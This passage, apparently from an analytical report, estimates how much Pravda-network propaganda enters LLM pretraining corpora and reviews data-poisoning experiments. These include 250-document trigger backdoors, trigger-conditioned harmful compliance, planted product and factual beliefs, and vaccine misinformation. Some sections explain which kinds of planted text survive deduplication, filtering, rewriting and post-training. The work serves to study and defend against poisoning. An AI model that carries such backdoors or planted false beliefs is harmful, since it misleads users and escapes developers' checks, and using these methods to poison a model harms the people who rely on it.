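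Waight and colleagues also report that matched documents are 41 times as numerous as pages from Chinese Wikipedia, but this compares text found anywhere on the web with pages from a single website. When they searched for Wikipedia's text in the same way, they matched 0.13 per cent of the corpus, so the state-coordinated text is about 12 times as common. This fairer ratio is still striking because the two collections they started from were similar in size, with about 730,000 state articles and 746,000 Wikipedia articles.

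Their figures are probably too low in other respects, because the two collections cover only part of what the Chinese state scripts or promotes. In a further check, Waight and colleagues matched a 5 per cent sample of the corpus against 7.2 million articles from Xinhua, the state news agency, and nearly 90,000 transcripts of the state broadcaster's evening news. Political documents again matched much more often than others.

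The corpus study measures the presence of propaganda in the training data. The same paper examines influence separately, by testing commercial models for memorised phrases and training a small model on scripted articles. Waight and colleagues think that any influence on models has so far been unintentional. The Chinese government wrote these texts for human readers, and they reached the training data because newspapers had to print them and other people reused the wording. They are therefore a poor guide to the Pravda network, which cannot order newspapers to print its articles and would have to rely on its own sites or on people who choose to copy from them.

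Nobody seems to have applied the method to the Pravda network, although it would suit the network's machine translations well. An English translation of an obscure Telegram post often exists only on a Pravda site, in wording that no other writer would produce. A 64-word match with such a translation would be good evidence that the text came from the network, whatever the page's address. The method would be less useful for TASS reports that the network copied, because a matching text in FineWeb could have come from either the network or TASS. It would miss pages that a language model has thoroughly reworded, as in the synthetic part of Nemotron-CC.

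### A count of "Pravda" pages that probably counts newspapers

In one published count, Brandizzi, who worked on the multilingual language model Teuken, claims to have found the Pravda network's pages in a filtered corpus, Nvidia's Nemotron. He searched it for "Pravda" domains and reports 30 matches per million documents in its high-quality part (21,998 documents) and 2 per million in its low-quality part (6,920 documents). If this were right, Nvidia's classifiers would have concentrated the propaganda in the high-quality part instead of helping to remove it.

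Brandizzi first searched Common Crawl for any address containing "pravda", then compiled a list of 306 domains from DFRLab and the security company Recorded Future. He searched 29.1 billion documents from 2013 to 2024 and found 879,992 matches for 2020 and 1,966,501 for 2024. Judging from these searches, most of the matches probably come from ordinary newspapers with "Pravda" in their names, but he doesn't publish the number of matches for each domain, so we can't confirm this directly.

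The dates don't fit the Pravda network, because none of its sites existed yet in 2020, only the group's older sites. Brandizzi describes the growth since 2013 as fivefold, but growth from his own 2013 figure of 3,783 documents would be about 520-fold.

The languages of the matches don't fit the network either. Ukrainian and Slovak each account for 34 per cent, which Brandizzi takes as a sign that the network targets countries near the war. But the Slovak newspaper Pravda, which has a large site, and Ukrainska Pravda, one of Ukraine's best-known independent news sites, are both unrelated to the network. Russian is missing from his five leading languages, although the network's older sites were mostly for Russian speakers. Perhaps the crawl data he searched left Russian out.

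A rough calculation for Slovak supports this explanation. If the Slovak share was the same in 2024 as over the whole period, that year's matches include about 660,000 Slovak pages. The newspaper's site had about 154,000 pages in the December 2025 crawl. If it had about as many in each of the ten crawls of 2024, it could have supplied about 1.5 million pages, more than twice the number of Slovak matches. Under Common Crawl's 2022 limits, a new Slovak site in the network could have supplied at most 10,000 pages in ten crawls.

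The English Pravda site can't account for the nearly 29,000 matches in Nemotron-CC. That corpus is in English and ends in July 2024, when Common Crawl held at most 37 articles from the site. Other sites in the network may have added some English pages, but the English editions of Ukrainska Pravda and of Pravda.ru, a Russian news site much older than the network, are far more likely sources.

If so, we would expect a higher rate in the high-quality part, because a quality classifier should prefer edited news articles to the average web page. The result would then be no evidence of how the filters treat machine-translated propaganda. Brandizzi also gives no figures for the medium levels, where an ordinary news report would most likely be placed. If his search included Nemotron-CC's synthetic rewrites, he could have counted a single high-quality page several times.

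The Nemotron and crawl figures can't be combined to give a survival rate, because the Nemotron matches are in English and Brandizzi's language breakdown of the crawl excludes English. He left it out for lack of computing power.

In a footnote, Brandizzi estimates that only 2.68 per cent of the documents he found are "hardcore propaganda". He got this figure by using a language model's embeddings to compare the documents with phrases such as "special military operation" and "Nazi regime in Kyiv". If the same percentage applied to the high-quality part of Nemotron, about 590 documents would remain, or fewer than one per million. Even this number is doubtful, because embeddings capture a text's subject better than its position. A Ukrainian report that rebuts the claim about Nazis could score as propaganda, while a slanted article on German energy prices could be missed.

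Brandizzi's question is still a good one, and a table of matches per domain would help answer it. Anyone could then subtract the newspapers and see how many pages from the network are left.

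## Calculating the share: millions of articles against trillions of tokens

Without a reliable count of the Pravda network's pages, we have to calculate its share of a corpus, which is

N × c × s × L / T

where N is the number of articles the network publishes, c is the fraction that a crawler collects, s is the fraction of those that survives filtering and deduplication, L is the average length of an article in tokens, and T is the number of tokens in the corpus.

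### The share of all text

We can take T to be FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens and N to be the usual estimate of 3.6 million articles a year. Nobody seems to have published an average article length, so we assume that L is 400 tokens, or about 300 English words. That makes a Pravda article somewhat shorter than an average FineWeb page, which has slightly over 600 tokens according to Li and colleagues' page counts. Even 400 tokens may be too high, because the network copies so much from Telegram, and a 100-word post has only about 130 tokens.

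If a crawler collected every article and no filter removed any, a year's output would come to 3.6 million × 400 = 1.44 billion tokens, or about 1 in 10,000 of the corpus. The 40,000 English pages that DFRLab counted in Common Crawl come to 16 million tokens, or about one in a million. Other assumptions give other results:

| Assumption | Tokens | Share of 15 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| A year's output, 1,000 tokens per article | 3.6 billion | 1 in 4,200 |
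| A year's output, 400 tokens per article | 1.44 billion | 1 in 10,400 |
| A year's output, 130 tokens per article | 468 million | 1 in 32,000 |
| 10% collected, 400 tokens | 144 million | 1 in 104,000 |
| 10% collected, a fifth of that kept, 400 tokens | 29 million | 1 in 520,000 |
| 40,000 archived English pages, 400 tokens | 16 million | 1 in 940,000 |
| 12,000 different pages among them | 4.8 million | 1 in 3.1 million |
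| 2,200 pages after filters like Dolma 3's | 0.9 million | 1 in 17 million |

Article length affects the share less than the other factors do. The share is about eight times larger for long articles than for short Telegram posts, while shares across the whole table vary by a factor of about 4,000.

The first five rows overstate the share in English, because the 3.6 million articles are in dozens of languages and FineWeb is only in English. But the rows cover only one year. Five years of output at the same rate would make up about 1 in 2,000 if all of it were collected and kept.

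The table also leaves out the original articles that the network copies. At 400 tokens each, the 8.26 million English pages from Russian state outlets in FineWeb contain 3.3 billion tokens, or 1 in every 4,500 tokens in the corpus. That is about 200 times as much text as the 40,000 Pravda pages.

### The share of one language

The network's share is hardest to raise in English. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes a 30-billion-parameter model for 34 European languages, built by the Latvian company Tilde. After filtering and deduplication, Tilde had 397.4 billion tokens of English but only 9.8 billion of Latvian. Tilde blocked the Pravda network's domains, so the calculation below is for a developer with the same amount of Latvian text and no such blocklist.

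Nobody appears to have published a count of the network's Latvian pages, so the number has to be assumed. Under Common Crawl's 2022 limits, a domain in the lowest tier could contribute 12,000 pages in twelve monthly crawls. At 400 tokens each, those pages would contain 4.8 million tokens, or 1 in 2,000 tokens of the Latvian text. An average site in the American Sunlight Project's sample would publish about 39,000 articles a year. If a crawler collected all of them and they all survived filtering, they would make up 1 in 630 tokens.

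So about 40,000 pages make up one token in a million of an English corpus and one in 630 of a Latvian one, a share about 1,500 times as large. The Latvian share is similar when counted in pages, since 12,000 pages would be 0.15 per cent of the 8.03 million in FineWeb2. Li and colleagues attribute only roughly 8,000 of those pages, about 0.1 per cent, to official state media of any country, so a single automated site could have more pages in the corpus than all of them combined.

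The network's share of the tokens isn't necessarily lower in a larger language, because the network publishes more in some larger languages. The Czech portal Centrum.cz reports 800,000 articles for the German edition. If a crawler collected them all, they would make 320 million tokens, or 1 in 550 of TildeOpen's 176.6 billion German tokens. If Common Crawl collects only 5 to 10 per cent of the German edition, as it seems to do with the English one, the share falls to between 1 in 5,500 and 1 in 11,000.

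A source can make up a tiny share of a whole dataset but a large share of one language. The 30,000 Uyghur pages from state media are more than a sixth of that language's pages in FineWeb2. FineWeb and FineWeb2 together hold very roughly 29 billion pages, so those 30,000 are about one page in a million of the total. The archived Pravda pages would make up almost exactly the same share of the English pages. On the figures above, the Pravda network is nowhere near a sixth of any language's text, but we could not rule that out from an overall share of one in a million alone.

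### The share of one topic

A model's answer to a question about Crimea depends mainly on text about Crimea. Football reports and recipes help the model to learn English, but they contain almost no information about who governs the peninsula. As a simplification, suppose that a developer trains a model on m pages that make a claim and k pages that contradict it, and that the model then repeats the claim with probability

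m / (m + k)

This formula doesn't include the trillions of tokens on other subjects. Real models do more than count pages, since they can also learn which kinds of writing tend to be unreliable. But the formula explains why a developer can't assume that a very large corpus dilutes every false claim.

In the Chinese audit by Waight and colleagues, counting only documents that mention political leaders or institutions raises the state-coordinated share from 1.64 per cent to between 3.3 and 24 per cent, which is 2 to 15 times as high. The choice of collection matters much less. Their companion page, *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?*, gives 2.1 per cent for mC4, which has the highest match rate of the five collections in CulturaX.

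Topic shares also differ between languages. When Li and colleagues sorted statements from Russian and Ukrainian state media into topics, more than 1,100 of the 1,476 English topics contained statements from Russian outlets only. In the countries' own languages, 236 of 247 topics had statements from both sides. Among the English topics on Crimea, Ukrainian outlets had their largest share, 21.2 per cent, in statements about the Mejlis, the Crimean Tatars' representative body. These shares leave out private newspapers.

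For the Pravda network, two invented cases show the range:

| | The war in Ukraine | An obscure false story |
|---|---|---|
| Pravda pages in the corpus | 40,000 | 50 |
| Other pages on the topic | 10 million | 10 |
| Pravda's share of the topic | 0.4% | 83% |
| Pravda's share of all tokens | 1 in a million | 1 in 750 million |

The obscure story takes up a tiny fraction of the tokens that the war does, but most of the corpus's text about it comes from the network. Researchers call a subject with so little reliable coverage a data void.

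Search-connected chatbots provide evidence that such voids matter. *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a study in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*, tested four chatbots with 13 prompts in April 2025 and collected 416 answers. Of these, 34 referred to Pravda sites. NewsGuard's very specific prompts produced 14 of the references, and the researchers' own prompts about details found only in Pravda stories, such as claims about laboratories in Armenia, produced the other 20. The three prompts about well-known, widely debunked claims produced none. The researchers conclude that gaps in reliable coverage explain these references better than successful grooming does.

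This result concerns retrieval, where one page is enough to fill a void. In training, the page first has to reach the corpus, and the second case's assumption of 50 pages is generous. If the network published 50 articles about the story and Common Crawl collected 5 to 10 per cent of them, only three to five would reach the archive, and the filters might remove those. The network has a large share of the pages about an obscure story, but those pages may be too few for a model to learn the claim.

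The network would benefit from publishing the same obscure claim in many different texts, which deduplication would keep. This would add pages making the claim without adding competing pages, at least until fact-checkers noticed.

### How mixture weights change the share

The calculations so far assume that a developer trains on each text once. In practice, developers give some sources or languages more weight. If source i has mixture weight wᵢ, and propaganda makes up a fraction pᵢ of its tokens, propaganda's share of the training tokens is the sum of wᵢ × pᵢ over all sources. If the training run has D tokens and source i has nᵢ, the model is trained on each of that source's pages wᵢ × D / nᵢ times on average.

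Upsampling means repeating a small source to give it more weight. Bergmanis and colleagues repeated their Latvian text 2.35 times, which turned 9.8 billion tokens into 22.9 billion and raised Latvian from 0.5 to 1.1 per cent of the total. Any propaganda in the Latvian text would also have more than doubled its share of the total, but its share of the Latvian text would have stayed the same, because upsampling repeats the accurate pages just as often. The model would still have been trained on each propaganda page 2.35 times instead of once, which could matter if the effect of propaganda depends on the absolute number of exposures. Bergmanis and colleagues capped repetition at 2.5 times because, they say, the risk of memorisation increases at three to four repetitions.

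Other multilingual models give small languages a smaller share of training. Bergmanis and colleagues report that EuroLLM spends about half of its training on English and 27 per cent on five large Western European languages. Another 14 per cent goes to large languages such as Chinese and Russian, which leaves 9 per cent for all the other European languages together. This limits how much propaganda in those languages influences the model as a whole, but it does not protect people who ask questions in a small language such as Latvian.

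Giving encyclopedias and books extra weight in training usually shrinks the propaganda's share. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reports that filtered Common Crawl text made up 82 per cent of the tokens collected for GPT-3 but 60 per cent of the training mix. If all the propaganda were in that text, the weights would reduce its share by about a quarter. The model was trained on Wikipedia's text about three times and on less than half of the Common Crawl text, so on a topic such as Crimea, a Wikipedia article would count for as much as several web pages. The extra weight does not help with a story too obscure for an encyclopedia, and a false claim that got into Wikipedia would be repeated in the same way.

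Some developers let a program choose how much weight each source gets. DoReMi, a method by Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), first trains a small reference model on a default mix of sources. It then trains a second small model and keeps raising the weight of the sources on which that model's predictions are furthest behind the reference model's. The average of these weights sets the mix for the large model. In a test on the Pile, an older collection of 22 sources, DoReMi raised the weight of the main web source from about 11 to about 61 per cent. Propaganda found only in that source would have grown more than fivefold as a share of the training data.

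A later method, RegMix, trains many small models on different mixes of data and uses the results to predict which mix will work best. Neither method measures the accuracy of the text, so each can raise or lower propaganda's share, depending on the weight it gives to web text. Developers can also apply these methods to topics instead of sources. If the resulting mix gives more weight to science and programming and less to politics, propaganda's share of all the training data falls, but its share of the political text doesn't change.

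Many developers also save selected text for the end of training, hoping it will have a stronger effect there. Textbooks, mathematics and strictly filtered web pages contain little propaganda, so its share normally falls in this phase. It may not fall if the selected text includes web pages rewritten by a language model, which may contain several clean restatements of a false claim, or if the developer uses the last phase to strengthen small languages. Bergmanis and colleagues gave languages equal exposure in the first 7.5 per cent and the last 25 per cent of training. If 34 languages had equal shares, Latvian would make up about 3 per cent of the last phase, nearly three times its share of the whole run. The figure would be somewhat lower if the phase also included code and mathematics.

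### Are 40,000 pages enough to skew answers?

Nobody seems to have argued in detail that trillions of tokens make the network's text negligible, but the figures lend that claim some support. TildeOpen was trained in roughly 424,000 batches of about 4.7 million tokens each, and its weights changed a little after each batch. The 40,000 archived pages would fill fewer than four of those batches. FineWeb also contains about 200 times as much English text from official Russian outlets as from the network, so on most subjects the network would add little new to a model trained on it.

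DFRLab argues from absolute numbers, citing an experiment by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute in which 250 malicious documents were enough to compromise models of up to 13 billion parameters. The 40,000 pages are 160 times as many, and even the 2,200 that might pass Dolma 3's filters are almost nine times as many. However, the malicious documents taught the models to respond to a trigger phrase that almost no other text contained, so they made up nearly all the text on their "topic". The experiment is therefore equally compatible with the view that topic share matters and the view that the count matters.

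If propaganda's influence depends on its share of the text about a topic, doubling the number of accurate pages about a false claim should roughly halve the influence of a small amount of propaganda. If only the number of propaganda articles matters, the extra pages should make no difference.

We can also use topic shares to test DFRLab's prediction that the 40,000 pages "will almost certainly skew" future answers. For n pages to make up at least a fraction q of a topic, there can be at most n × (1 − q) / q other pages about it. For the 40,000 pages to make up a tenth, all of them would have to be about that one topic, and there could be at most 360,000 others. If only 2,200 pages pass the filters, the limit is 19,800. The war in Ukraine, NATO and sanctions almost certainly have far more coverage than that in English. We don't know whether answers change at a tenth, but the network would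 probably fall well short of that share on subjects this broad.

The network's effect also depends on how much other coverage the corpus contains. Suppose a corpus has 1,000 independent pages about an allegation and 500 from RT and TASS that support it. Adding 40 Pravda pages raises the supporting share from 33 to 35 per cent. If the allegation comes from a Telegram channel and no other site has covered it in English, the same 40 pages make the supporting share 100 per cent. DFRLab's "almost certainly" is therefore too strong for the broad issues its wording suggests, but an effect on some obscure claims is plausible.

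DFRLab's expectation of a clearer effect outside English has more support, because the network's share of Latvian text is much higher than its share of English text. But even the highest estimate for Latvian is below 1 per cent. In Latvian, too, the network would matter mainly on subjects that few other people had written about.

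## Training experiments: how much text changes a model

Whether a share of one token in a million, or one in 630, matters depends on how much text it takes to change a model's answers. Researchers study this by adding exact amounts of text to a model's training data and comparing the result with models trained without it. However, the models in these experiments are much smaller than commercial ones, and the added text is usually quite unlike a news article.

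### Chinese state media added to Llama 2

Waight and colleagues tested the effect of real propaganda on Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta that had learned mostly from English. They used continued pretraining, which means training a finished base model on more documents. They trained one version on news articles scripted by the Chinese state, another on unscripted articles from state-controlled outlets, and a third on ordinary Chinese web text from CulturaX.

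The researchers then asked the retrained model about Chinese leaders, institutions and politics, and compared each answer with a baseline model's. The baseline had no added documents, only instruction tuning, which is later training on example questions and answers that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. If the documents had no effect, the retrained model would give the more favourable answer about half the time. With 6,400 scripted documents, it did so in nearly 80 per cent of comparisons when the questions were in Chinese.

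The team's Good Authority article, *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, gives an example. Before the added training, the model was asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy and answered that it is, with power concentrated in the central government. After the training, it denied that China is an autocracy and described Chinese socialism as a form of democracy.

The 80 per cent figure counts how often answers became more favourable, not by how much, so a slight change of tone in most answers would produce it. According to the team's companion page, *How state coordinated media exposure during pretraining shapes model responses*, all three sets of documents made the answers more favourable, with scripted news having the strongest effect. The effect of scripted news over ordinary Chinese text is therefore smaller than the 30 points between 80 per cent and chance.

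Ordinary web text may have this effect because people in China write under censorship, so criticism of the government is rare even on private sites. It also contains official wording. At the rate Waight and colleagues found in CulturaX, about 105 of 6,400 random documents would match state-coordinated media. Alternatively, Llama 2's Chinese may have been so limited that its answers relied mainly on its English training data, and training on any Chinese text would have reduced that reliance. A summary of Waight and colleagues' paper on media researcher Fabio Giglietto's website mentions a replication with the newer Llama 3.1, which makes this explanation less likely to account for the whole effect.

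The change carried over to other languages, most strongly to traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share many characters with the simplified Chinese of the documents, so the model processes some of the same tokens. The effect was weaker in English than in Chinese. Russian propaganda might likewise influence a model's answers in Bulgarian or Ukrainian, which also use Cyrillic, more than its answers in English, but nobody seems to have tested this.

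### Why the last documents weigh more

In their Good Authority article, the researchers advise caution about this result because recently added documents are more likely to influence a model. Each batch of training text changes the model's weights slightly to fit that batch. Later batches change the same weights to fit other text, and over thousands of batches they partly undo the earlier changes. Text at the very end of pretraining has little or nothing after it to undo its effect.

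Waight and colleagues added their documents after the original pretraining finished. Suppose instead that a developer scattered 40,000 Pravda pages at random through a training run as long as TildeOpen's, which had about 424,000 batches. On average, one page would appear about every ten batches, among tens of millions of tokens of other text.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) observed this kind of fading in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German whenever a prompt contained a trigger phrase. Once the model switched nearly every time, they trained it on clean text alone for at least 1,700 more batches. The behavior slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had originally mixed the trigger documents into the training data.

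Packing many special documents into each batch did not help the model learn, and it needed more of them in total. Souly and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain number of successive adjustments to learn a behaviour, and a batch produces only one adjustment even if it contains 30 special documents. Text added at the end of training therefore probably has an advantage because it is recent, not because it is concentrated.

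Developers usually reduce the size of each adjustment towards the end of a training run, which gives the last documents less influence, but anyone who continues training a finished model can raise it again. It would probably take more than 6,400 scattered articles to match Waight and colleagues' result. How many more is unknown, because no published experiment seems to have compared the two arrangements using the same news text.

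### What 250 documents taught

Many warnings about propaganda in training data cite a figure of 250 documents, which comes from the main experiment by Souly and colleagues. They trained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and planted 100, 250 or 500 documents throughout the training data. Each contained a rare trigger phrase followed by gibberish.

Models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the phrase when trained on 250 of the special documents, but not when trained on 100. The largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest, but they needed no more special documents. Halving or doubling the amount of ordinary text for the two smaller sizes also had little effect.

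The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 1 in 620,000 of the training tokens for a 13-billion-parameter model. The archived English Pravda pages would make up a similar share (1 in 940,000) of a corpus the size of FineWeb, but this similarity alone does not show that they could have a similar effect.

But the trigger phrase doesn't compete with any other text, so in the simplified formula for competing claims, m / (m + k), the number of contradicting pages k stays at zero however much ordinary text the developer adds. Many pages do contradict the claim that NATO started the war in Ukraine, so the experiment doesn't show that 250 articles can change what a model answers about the war.

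DFRLab's audit repeats the common misreading that 250 documents are enough to "compromise the answers" of very large and highly capable models. In the experiment, the models produced gibberish only when the prompt contained the trigger phrase. A model with 13 billion parameters is also not very large, since the Llama model that DFRLab used in its own tests has about 30 times as many. DFRLab also says that only a full retrain can repair a compromised model, but Souly and colleagues' tests suggest that further training on clean text may remove such behaviour in some cases.

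Souly and colleagues leave open whether the behaviour would last through the later training of a commercial chatbot, and whether more complex behaviour would take more documents.

In another of their tests, contradictory examples had almost no effect. The team fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on harmful requests, half paired with refusals and half with a trigger phrase and a harmful answer. The model learned both responses because the trigger phrase reliably distinguished the two cases. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

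A model might separate propaganda from other text in a similar way. If Pravda pages have recognisable wording, a model could learn to continue such a page in the same style without repeating its claims when asked a neutral question. Propaganda would then affect answers mainly when a user's question was worded like the propaganda.

One hundred documents were too few to teach the models the gibberish response, even without any competing text. This also matters for obscure stories, because Common Crawl may collect only a handful of the network's pages about each one. The minimum number of examples may be lower or higher for a plain statement of fact, so the threshold doesn't carry over directly.

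### Planted preferences and facts

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested whether planted text could change a model's preferences and factual answers. They trained models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1 per cent of which came from short invented dialogues. In each dialogue, an assistant either preferred one product to another, such as HP printers to Epson printers, or gave a false answer to a factual comparison, such as that Mont Blanc is taller than Mount Everest. The dialogues covered 50 comparisons of each kind and contained no trigger phrase, so the planted answers could reach any user who asked about these subjects.

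The team tested the models on new questions about the same comparisons, checking whether each model gave a higher probability to the planted answer or its opposite, for example "Citroen is better than Renault" or "Renault is better than Citroen". Models trained on the dialogues consistently gave a higher probability to the planted answers, for facts as well as products.

The planted text made up 0.1 per cent of the corpus, which is 100 million tokens, or a million for each comparison. If a dialogue averaged 50 tokens, the models were trained on about 20,000 dialogues per comparison. The team had only 40 training questions for each comparison, so each question would have come up about 500 times. The rest of the corpus may contain fewer than 20,000 passages that directly compare the heights of Mont Blanc and Everest, so the planted text could easily have been most of the text on that topic.

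Zhang and colleagues argue that such dialogues would probably pass most filters, because they are in English and lack the stray formatting that filters detect. They did not test this. The dialogues used five chat layouts, so deduplication that removes exact copies would leave at most about 200 of the 20,000 for each comparison. FineWeb's 50-word minimum would also remove a page with only one short dialogue. Thousands of separately reworded articles would be much more likely to pass both steps.

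*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* repeated the test with smaller amounts of more natural text. Each model learned about one pair of companies, such as Boeing and Airbus or Pfizer and Moderna, from 40 short texts that favoured one of them for different reasons, such as safety or cost. Some models received these texts as labelled dialogues, and others received them without labels. The planted text made up 0.1, 0.01 or 0.001 per cent of the training tokens. It produced a clear shift towards the favoured company on 20 new examples for each pair.

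The same study had a language model rewrite planted text, as Nvidia did with web pages for Nemotron-CC. Rewriting removed the signal from gibberish and similar attacks, but about two thirds of the claims meant to change a belief survived. Cleaning up unnatural text therefore gives much less protection against ordinary false statements.

Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, replaced 0.001 per cent of 100 billion training tokens with about 2,000 whole generated articles containing misinformation about vaccines. The resulting model produced 4.8 per cent more harmful content, even though vaccines are widely covered and the training data also contained a good deal of accurate text about them. Poisoned models scored as well as clean ones on standard medical benchmarks, so a developer who looked only at those scores would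 have missed the change.

### What later training removes

Most people use models that have been through post-training, in which developers train a base model to follow instructions and avoid harmful answers. Zhang and colleagues applied two common forms of post-training, first on example answers and then on pairs of better and worse answers. The planted beliefs persisted through both, but an attack meant to make the models comply with harmful requests did not measurably persist.

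This difference makes sense if post-training mainly changes what its examples cover. The safety examples directly opposed harmful compliance but probably did not mention printers or the height of Mont Blanc. If post-training works this way, a false claim about an obscure event in Armenia would be more likely to persist than one about a subject developers deliberately address, such as election fraud.

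Instruction tuning removed more of the shift in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. The smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40 per cent of it, while models with 709 million or more kept less than 15 per cent. That is encouraging for larger models, but the trend may not continue at commercial scale. The largest model tested had only 1.3 billion parameters, and Zhang and colleagues saw no clear relationship between model size and the persistence of planted beliefs in models of up to 7 billion. The two studies also used different post-training data.

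Post-training can also introduce political bias. *It's the humans, not the data* (2026) compares seven families of models before and after post-training and argues that geopolitical bias originates there. Its results for language are more mixed than the title suggests, because all seven base models were already more favourable to China in Chinese than in English, by between 0.06 and 0.81 points on the study's scale. If language made no difference, the chance of all seven differing in the same direction would be less than 2 per cent.

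After post-training, five of the seven models were still more favourable in Chinese. The differences now ranged from −0.99 for Qwen, which was already strongly favourable in English, to +2.64 for Mistral. So post-training can have a much larger effect on individual models than the original language difference did. But the pattern in the base models fits Waight and colleagues' view that text from a controlled media environment also influences a model. A slanted answer from a finished chatbot is therefore weak evidence about its pretraining data unless the auditor can also test the base model.

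### When true and false answers compete

None of these experiments controls how much accurate text the planted text has to compete with. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, did this with mathematics problems. Each problem appeared in the training data once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. Krestnikov then measured the correct answer's share of the probability:

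P(correct) / (P(correct) + total P of all possible wrong answers)

A model that simply reproduces how often each answer appeared would score 50 per cent.

When the errors were random, the largest of the first four models, with 86 million parameters, scored 59 per cent. The three smaller models showed no preference for correct answers. When all the errors for one type of problem followed the same false rule, no model preferred the correct answers, and scores ranged from 43.5 to 48.8 per cent. The scores were slightly closer to 50 when Krestnikov compared only answers of equal length.

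These models therefore learned a consistent falsehood about as readily as the truth when both were equally common. The one exception was a false rule that changed only the first multiplication in a calculation, where the 86-million-parameter model gave the correct answer 55.6 per cent of the time.

In another test, Krestnikov used models of 418 million to 3 billion parameters and varied how the training data paired wrong answers with problems. When the models could learn the pattern behind the pairing, the correct answer's share fell from 55 to 43 per cent. Errors become harder to filter out when a model can predict where they will occur.

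This suggests that propaganda repeating one story would influence a model more than propaganda telling many incompatible ones. If Telegram channels blame five different culprits for an explosion, their stories might act partly as noise in training, whereas the same number of pages blaming one culprit would form a pattern the model could learn. The Pravda network copies from many channels and probably publishes both consistent and conflicting stories.

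However, a model can learn the rules of arithmetic from thousands of other problems and use them to tell a correct solution from a random error. It has far less information to help it judge who fired a missile. Krestnikov's random-error result may therefore overstate how well models reject false news. If training has only a weak built-in bias toward the truth in such cases, accurate answers depend mainly on accurate pages outnumbering false ones, or on the model learning which kinds of text are reliable.

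Krestnikov cites earlier research in which models trained on conflicting information followed the more formal and better-written text. This suggests that clumsy machine translations should influence a model less than polished reports from a fake think tank. But nobody seems to have tested this by training otherwise identical models on fluent and badly translated versions of the same propaganda.

### Frequency and repetition

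Older research on ordinary facts helps explain why both the number and the wording of articles matter. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, found that models answer a question more accurately when more training documents mention both its subject and its answer. The same relationship should give the Pravda network more influence on a model's answers about obscure claims that it repeats many times, and should favor accurate reporting on widely covered subjects.

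*Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2022) reports that one 61-word sentence appeared more than 60,000 times in C4. Models trained on deduplicated data reproduced memorised text about a tenth as often. But reciting a passage is different from using its content to answer a new question, so a reduction in recitation doesn't show an equal reduction in influence.

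In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) inserted invented facts into training data and tracked how well the model retained them. Each exposure made the model more likely to predict a fact, but the gain faded as training continued. It faded faster in models trained on duplicated text. Different wordings of one claim may therefore have a more lasting effect than the same number of exact copies, and the reworded versions are also more likely to survive deduplication.

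### Share or number of articles

In the experiments on belief, the planted text was usually a larger share of the training data than the Pravda network's text is likely to be. The table converts each share into the equivalent number of 400-token articles in a corpus of 15 trillion tokens.

| Share of tokens | Equivalent number of articles | Experiments at this dose |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 37.5 million | Zhang and colleagues, all 100 comparisons together |
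| 0.01% | 3.75 million | *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, middle dose |
| 0.001% | 375,000 | Alber and colleagues, on vaccines |
| 0.00016% | 60,000 | Souly and colleagues, trigger phrase only |

Zhang and colleagues' dose also comes to 0.001 per cent for each comparison. If a claim's share of all tokens determines its influence, the network would need roughly 375,000 articles about one subject to match the experiment on vaccines. That is about a tenth of the network's estimated yearly output in all languages, and far more than the number of its English pages that Common Crawl had collected on all subjects. If the number of articles determines influence instead, about 2,000 on one subject might be enough.

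Souly and colleagues' results support the view that, for trigger phrases, the number of planted texts matters rather than their share of the training data. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* gives a weak hint of the opposite for beliefs. At a fixed share, its largest model was trained on 20 times as much planted text as its smallest, because it had 20 times as much training data. Yet the base models shifted by roughly the same amount at every size. If only the number of texts mattered, the larger models should have shifted more. But the higher doses may already have pushed the models close to the maximum score, leaving little room for more text to have a visible effect.

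The vaccine experiment is the closest match for thousands of reworded articles that face a larger body of contrary text, because it mixed complete articles into pretraining on a subject where accurate text is common. It suggests that a few thousand articles on one subject can have a small but measurable effect on a small model trained on 100 billion tokens. A modern corpus has 150 times as many tokens and a correspondingly larger amount of accurate text about vaccines, and the experiment doesn't show whether the effect would survive that dilution.

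In small languages, propaganda could make up a share of the training text closer to the doses tested. One unblocked Pravda edition could make up between 0.05 and 0.16 per cent of a Latvian corpus like TildeOpen's. But its pages would cover hundreds of subjects, whereas all the planted text in the experiments covered one subject or a fixed list of comparisons. If 1 per cent of the edition's articles made a particular claim, they would account for at most 0.0016 per cent of the Latvian text, which is about the dose used in the vaccine experiment. Llama 2's response to Chinese text suggests that models may also be easier to influence in languages with little training data, although Latvian news is not subject to Chinese censorship and would supply more text that contradicts the propaganda.

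Researchers could test whether the share or the number of propaganda articles matters by training several models on the same 2,000 propaganda articles and varying only the number of accurate articles about the same events. They could then replace the 2,000 articles with copies of one, or attach the outlet's name to every article to see whether the model learns to discount unreliable sources. Models of about a billion parameters would be large enough for a first test. Researchers have already trained many models of that size for the experiments on trigger phrases, but nobody appears to have run these tests with political news.

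## Tests of what trained models have memorised

Outsiders can't repeat these experiments on commercial models, and most developers don't disclose their training data. But outsiders can test a finished model for signs that it was trained on a particular text. They usually do this with a completion test, giving the model the start of a known text and checking whether it produces the rest.

### How a completion test works

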